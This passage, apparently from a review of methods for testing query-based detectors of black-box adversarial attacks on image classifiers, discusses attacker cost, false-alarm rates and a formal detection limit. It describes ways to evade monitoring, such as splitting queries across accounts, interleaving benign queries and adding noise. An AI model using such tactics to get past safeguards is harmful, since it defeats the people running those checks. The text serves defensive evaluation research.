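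A tester should reproduce a known attack on an older detector before trying it on a new one. When Lee and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, their version of the 2023 method failed even against the older Blacklight, so its failure against the new detector may only mean that their version of the attack was weak.

Results for unmodified attacks also differ between papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that Blacklight detected 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, while Blacklight's inventors had measured 95%. The two teams may have set up the attack differently, but an operator who reads only one of the papers would be badly misled.

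The tester should try several attacks that need few queries, and report the most successful as well as the average. Against Query Provenance Analysis on CIFAR-10, for example, Square did about five times as well as the overall average, so a real attacker would choose it. Adding tricks to an attack can weaken it. SurFree succeeded against Blacklight in 79% of CIFAR-10 runs when it replaced refused queries, but in 4% when Feng and colleagues also disguised its queries with rotations, shifts and zooming.

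A test should include at least one attack that learns from refusals and at least one that targets whatever is new in the detector. Li, Zhang and colleagues considered whether an attacker could escape their query trees by taking larger steps. They argued that this would make the attack fail too often, and tested only two existing ways of adapting. Ali and colleagues later found another way, by changing the surroundings of the picture.

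The attack should also send files that a real service would accept. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that many research attacks measure distances much finer than the smallest difference between two ordinary image files. When they attacked a commercial filter for adult images, which accepts only ordinary files, they needed noticeable changes of about 12.5% of the colour range, compared with about 3% in the laboratory for a similar number of flagged queries.

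The number of test images also matters. If an attack fails on all 20 test images, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails on all 100, the upper limit is about 3%. Finally, people who did not design the detector should attack it, which is easier if its designers publish the code, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did.

### Counting the cost of an attack

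A detector can catch most queries and still leave the attack cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c₁)

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c₁ is the extra cost of a flagged one, such as the risk of losing an account. By a flagged query they mean one that the model itself labels as bad, for example as an obscene picture. A similarity detector might flag quite different queries, so a test should count the two separately.

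Existing hard-label attacks do little to avoid such labels. On ImageNet, between 50% and 84% of their queries got the label the attacker was trying to escape. Debenedetti and colleagues modified the attacks to approach the boundary mostly from the harmless side, which takes more queries in total but results in fewer flagged ones. Against the commercial filter, the modification raised the number of queries needed from 225 to 311 but reduced the number flagged from 172 to 79.

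Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations, according to the policy that Debenedetti and colleagues cite. If the attacker switched to a new account after each restriction, the original attack would take 25 accounts and the modified one 12. An attacker who waited out the restrictions could use fewer accounts.

Trading more total queries for fewer flagged ones is less attractive for HopSkipJump. The original attack needs 1,752 queries on ImageNet, 953 of them flagged. The modified one reduces the flagged queries to about 610 but needs more than 1.1 million queries in total. It is cheaper only if being flagged costs more than about 3,300 times as much as sending a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000 on large social networks, so the modified attack could cost less or more than the original.

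Account prices can affect the cost of an attack more than either kind of query does. At the prices used earlier, the HopSkipJump attack on Chen and colleagues' detector in the 2023 test would cost about $7 in queries and accounts. If stricter identity checks raised the price of an account to $10, the same attack would cost about $212, although the detector would be no better at recognising it.

Test results should therefore include the attack's success rate, the number of queries, flags and accounts, the money spent and the time taken. The averages should include failed runs, since those also use the attacker's resources.

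### Why account counts don't compare across papers

Published counts of the accounts an attacker needs often describe different tasks. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT, a 2021 detector for model copying, forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. When Chen and colleagues tested their own detector, the best attack would have used up 97 accounts, but Feng and colleagues beat that detector with between 2 and 21. The attacks in these last two studies aimed to get one picture misclassified, not to copy a model, so the counts don't show whether SEAT or Chen and colleagues' detector is stronger.

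Counts can differ within one paper for similar reasons. In the 2023 test, the three attacks that could succeed with any wrong label used 2 to 14 accounts, while the three that had to produce a particular wrong label used 18 to 21.

NES and Square also limited the largest change to any colour value, while the other four attacks limited the overall size of the change. These limits can allow very different pictures. Suppose the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image each lie between 0 and 1. If no value may change by more than 0.05, an attacker could shift every value by up to that amount. If 0.05 is instead the limit on the root-mean-square change, the attacker could switch seven values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

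The choice can reverse a result, as it did when Ali and colleagues tested Square against GWAD. Account counts are comparable only if the attackers had the same goal, saw the same outputs and had the same limit on the finished image.

### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones would produce these alarms:

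| | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,899 |

Only 8% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Published tests often use a much larger share of attacks than the 0.01% of queries in the example above. Li, Zhang and colleagues made attacks 1% of all queries, which they describe as simulating real conditions, and found that 98% of the queries their detector flagged were attacks. At 0.01%, with the detector's average detection rate of 96% and false-positive rate of 0.04%, only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

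Counting flags by account can help. Suppose the legitimate queries come from 100,000 customers who each send 100 a day, and false alarms are independent. About 9,500 customers would get at least one flag in a day, but only about 15 would get three or more. If the hostile queries came from ten accounts, each would get about 90 flags. Selecting every account with at least three flags would give about 25 accounts, ten of them hostile. But an attacker who spread the same queries over 500 accounts would send only two from each, so none would reach three flags.

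False alarms are rarely independent, because a customer with a fixed camera may set off hundreds. The choice of honest traffic for a test therefore matters as much as the choice of attack. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Such random pairs resemble the queries of customers who send unrelated photographs, but not of those who send video.

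Detectors should also be compared at the same false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of Blacklight. The first flagged every attack but also about two-thirds of the honest runs. The second, tuned for overall accuracy, flagged no honest runs but caught only 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. A rival detector could look better or worse than Blacklight depending on which version its designers compared it with.

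### A formal limit on detection

Hooda and colleagues proved a general limit for detectors that compare pairs of queries. Suppose a detector turns each input into a list of features and flags a query whose features lie within a distance τ of an earlier one's. The attacker takes a natural input made up of d numbers and adds noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. Then

detection rate ≤ γ(d/2, r²/2) / Γ(d/2), where r = (K₂ / K₁) × (M / β) × 1 / (1 − α)

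Here M is the average distance between two natural inputs, and α is the share of natural pairs that the detector wrongly matches. Turning inputs into features multiplies every distance by a factor between K₁ and K₂. Γ and γ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions, which together give the probability that the squares of d random draws from a standard normal distribution sum to at most r².

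The proof starts from the earlier limit on τ, M / (1 − α), which here becomes K₂M / (1 − α). Noise longer than τ / K₁ always escapes detection, because it puts the features more than τ apart. The detection rate is therefore at most the probability that the noise is shorter than K₂M / (K₁(1 − α)).

For a single number (d = 1), with K₁ = K₂, M = 10 and α = 0.1%, the limit is 95% for noise with a standard deviation of 5 and 38% for noise with a standard deviation of 20.

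When the input contains more numbers, the limit becomes too loose to predict when a real detector will fail. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so noise on the image has a length close to 55β. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and M is again 10, the limit stays near 100% until β approaches 0.18, or 18% of the colour range. But in Hooda and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, Blacklight and PIHA struggled with noise above about 1%.

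The assumptions also limit how far the theorem applies:

- α refers to pairs, not queries. With a million pictures in the store, wrongly matching two pairs in a billion would be enough to flag about 0.2% of legitimate queries.
- The proof compares a noisy query only with the picture it came from. A real detector might also match it with another of the attacker's queries.
- K₁ must be above zero, so two different inputs can't have identical features. Blacklight and PIHA often give slightly different pictures the same fingerprint, which makes K₁ zero and the limit meaningless. Hooda and colleagues had to estimate the ratio from 10,000 pairs of pictures instead.
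- The theorem doesn't cover detectors that examine how a whole series of queries develops.

The theorem doesn't show that attackers must succeed, because more noise also makes their estimates of the slope less useful. A test has to measure whether, as noise increases, the queries become useless to the attacker before the detector fails to catch them.

### Are the attackers in these tests too powerful?

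Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that academic tests already favour the attacker because they treat a model as if it stood alone, when it is usually a small part of a larger system with passwords, logs and staff who respond to alarms. A login page locks an account after a few wrong passwords, but most attacks in the literature assume that nobody reacts to thousands of strange queries. Eykholt and colleagues blame this assumption for the slow progress of defences. In 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks at two leading security conferences and only four on defences.

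One example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who can see inside the detection model. Even in the version where the attacker has only partial knowledge, they need to know roughly 24,700 of a week's access requests. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Someone with enough access to the hospital's computers to see 24,700 requests could probably bypass the software.

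Eykholt and colleagues also criticise influential 2018 guidance that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand attempts was not meaningful. That guidance may be sensible for testing a model's own robustness, but it makes little sense for a query detector, whose purpose is to limit the number of attempts.

Their own experiments give the argument mixed support. They ran the Square attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a version of Blacklight that remembered only the last 50 queries, and they counted a run as failed at the first alarm. Square succeeded in 24 of 100 runs against an ordinary classifier and 13 against one trained to resist adversarial examples. Against the second classifier, it succeeded in 23 runs when it inserted 35 rounds of benign queries between attack rounds. With longer gaps, nearly every attack succeeded.

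Acting on the first alarm would also be difficult in a busy service, where most alarms may be false. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. This is encouraging for a store shared by many users, but collections of separate examples are an easier test than a customer's own series of similar files. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring only slows an attacker who keeps probing, and that an attacker could use innocent queries to train a substitute model and attack that offline.

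Eykholt and colleagues' argument is strongest for systems that give the attacker no direct reply. A program that monitors a company's network for malware doesn't have to tell the intruder what it found, so an attack that learns from refusals gets little information. The argument is weaker for services that sell answers to the public. The AI Security Institute's 2026 search showed that a query attack can defeat commercial safeguards for a few hundred dollars, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans, which is the sort of assumption that Eykholt and colleagues criticise.

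Testers can address both concerns by running each attack twice, once against the detector alone and once against the full service, with its bans, identity checks and human reviewers. The first run shows how much protection would remain if the other measures failed, and the second shows how hard an attack would be today. Eykholt and colleagues also want outside testers and designers to work together after a defence fails, as happened with AI-Guardian, whose designers improved it after outside testers exposed its flaws.
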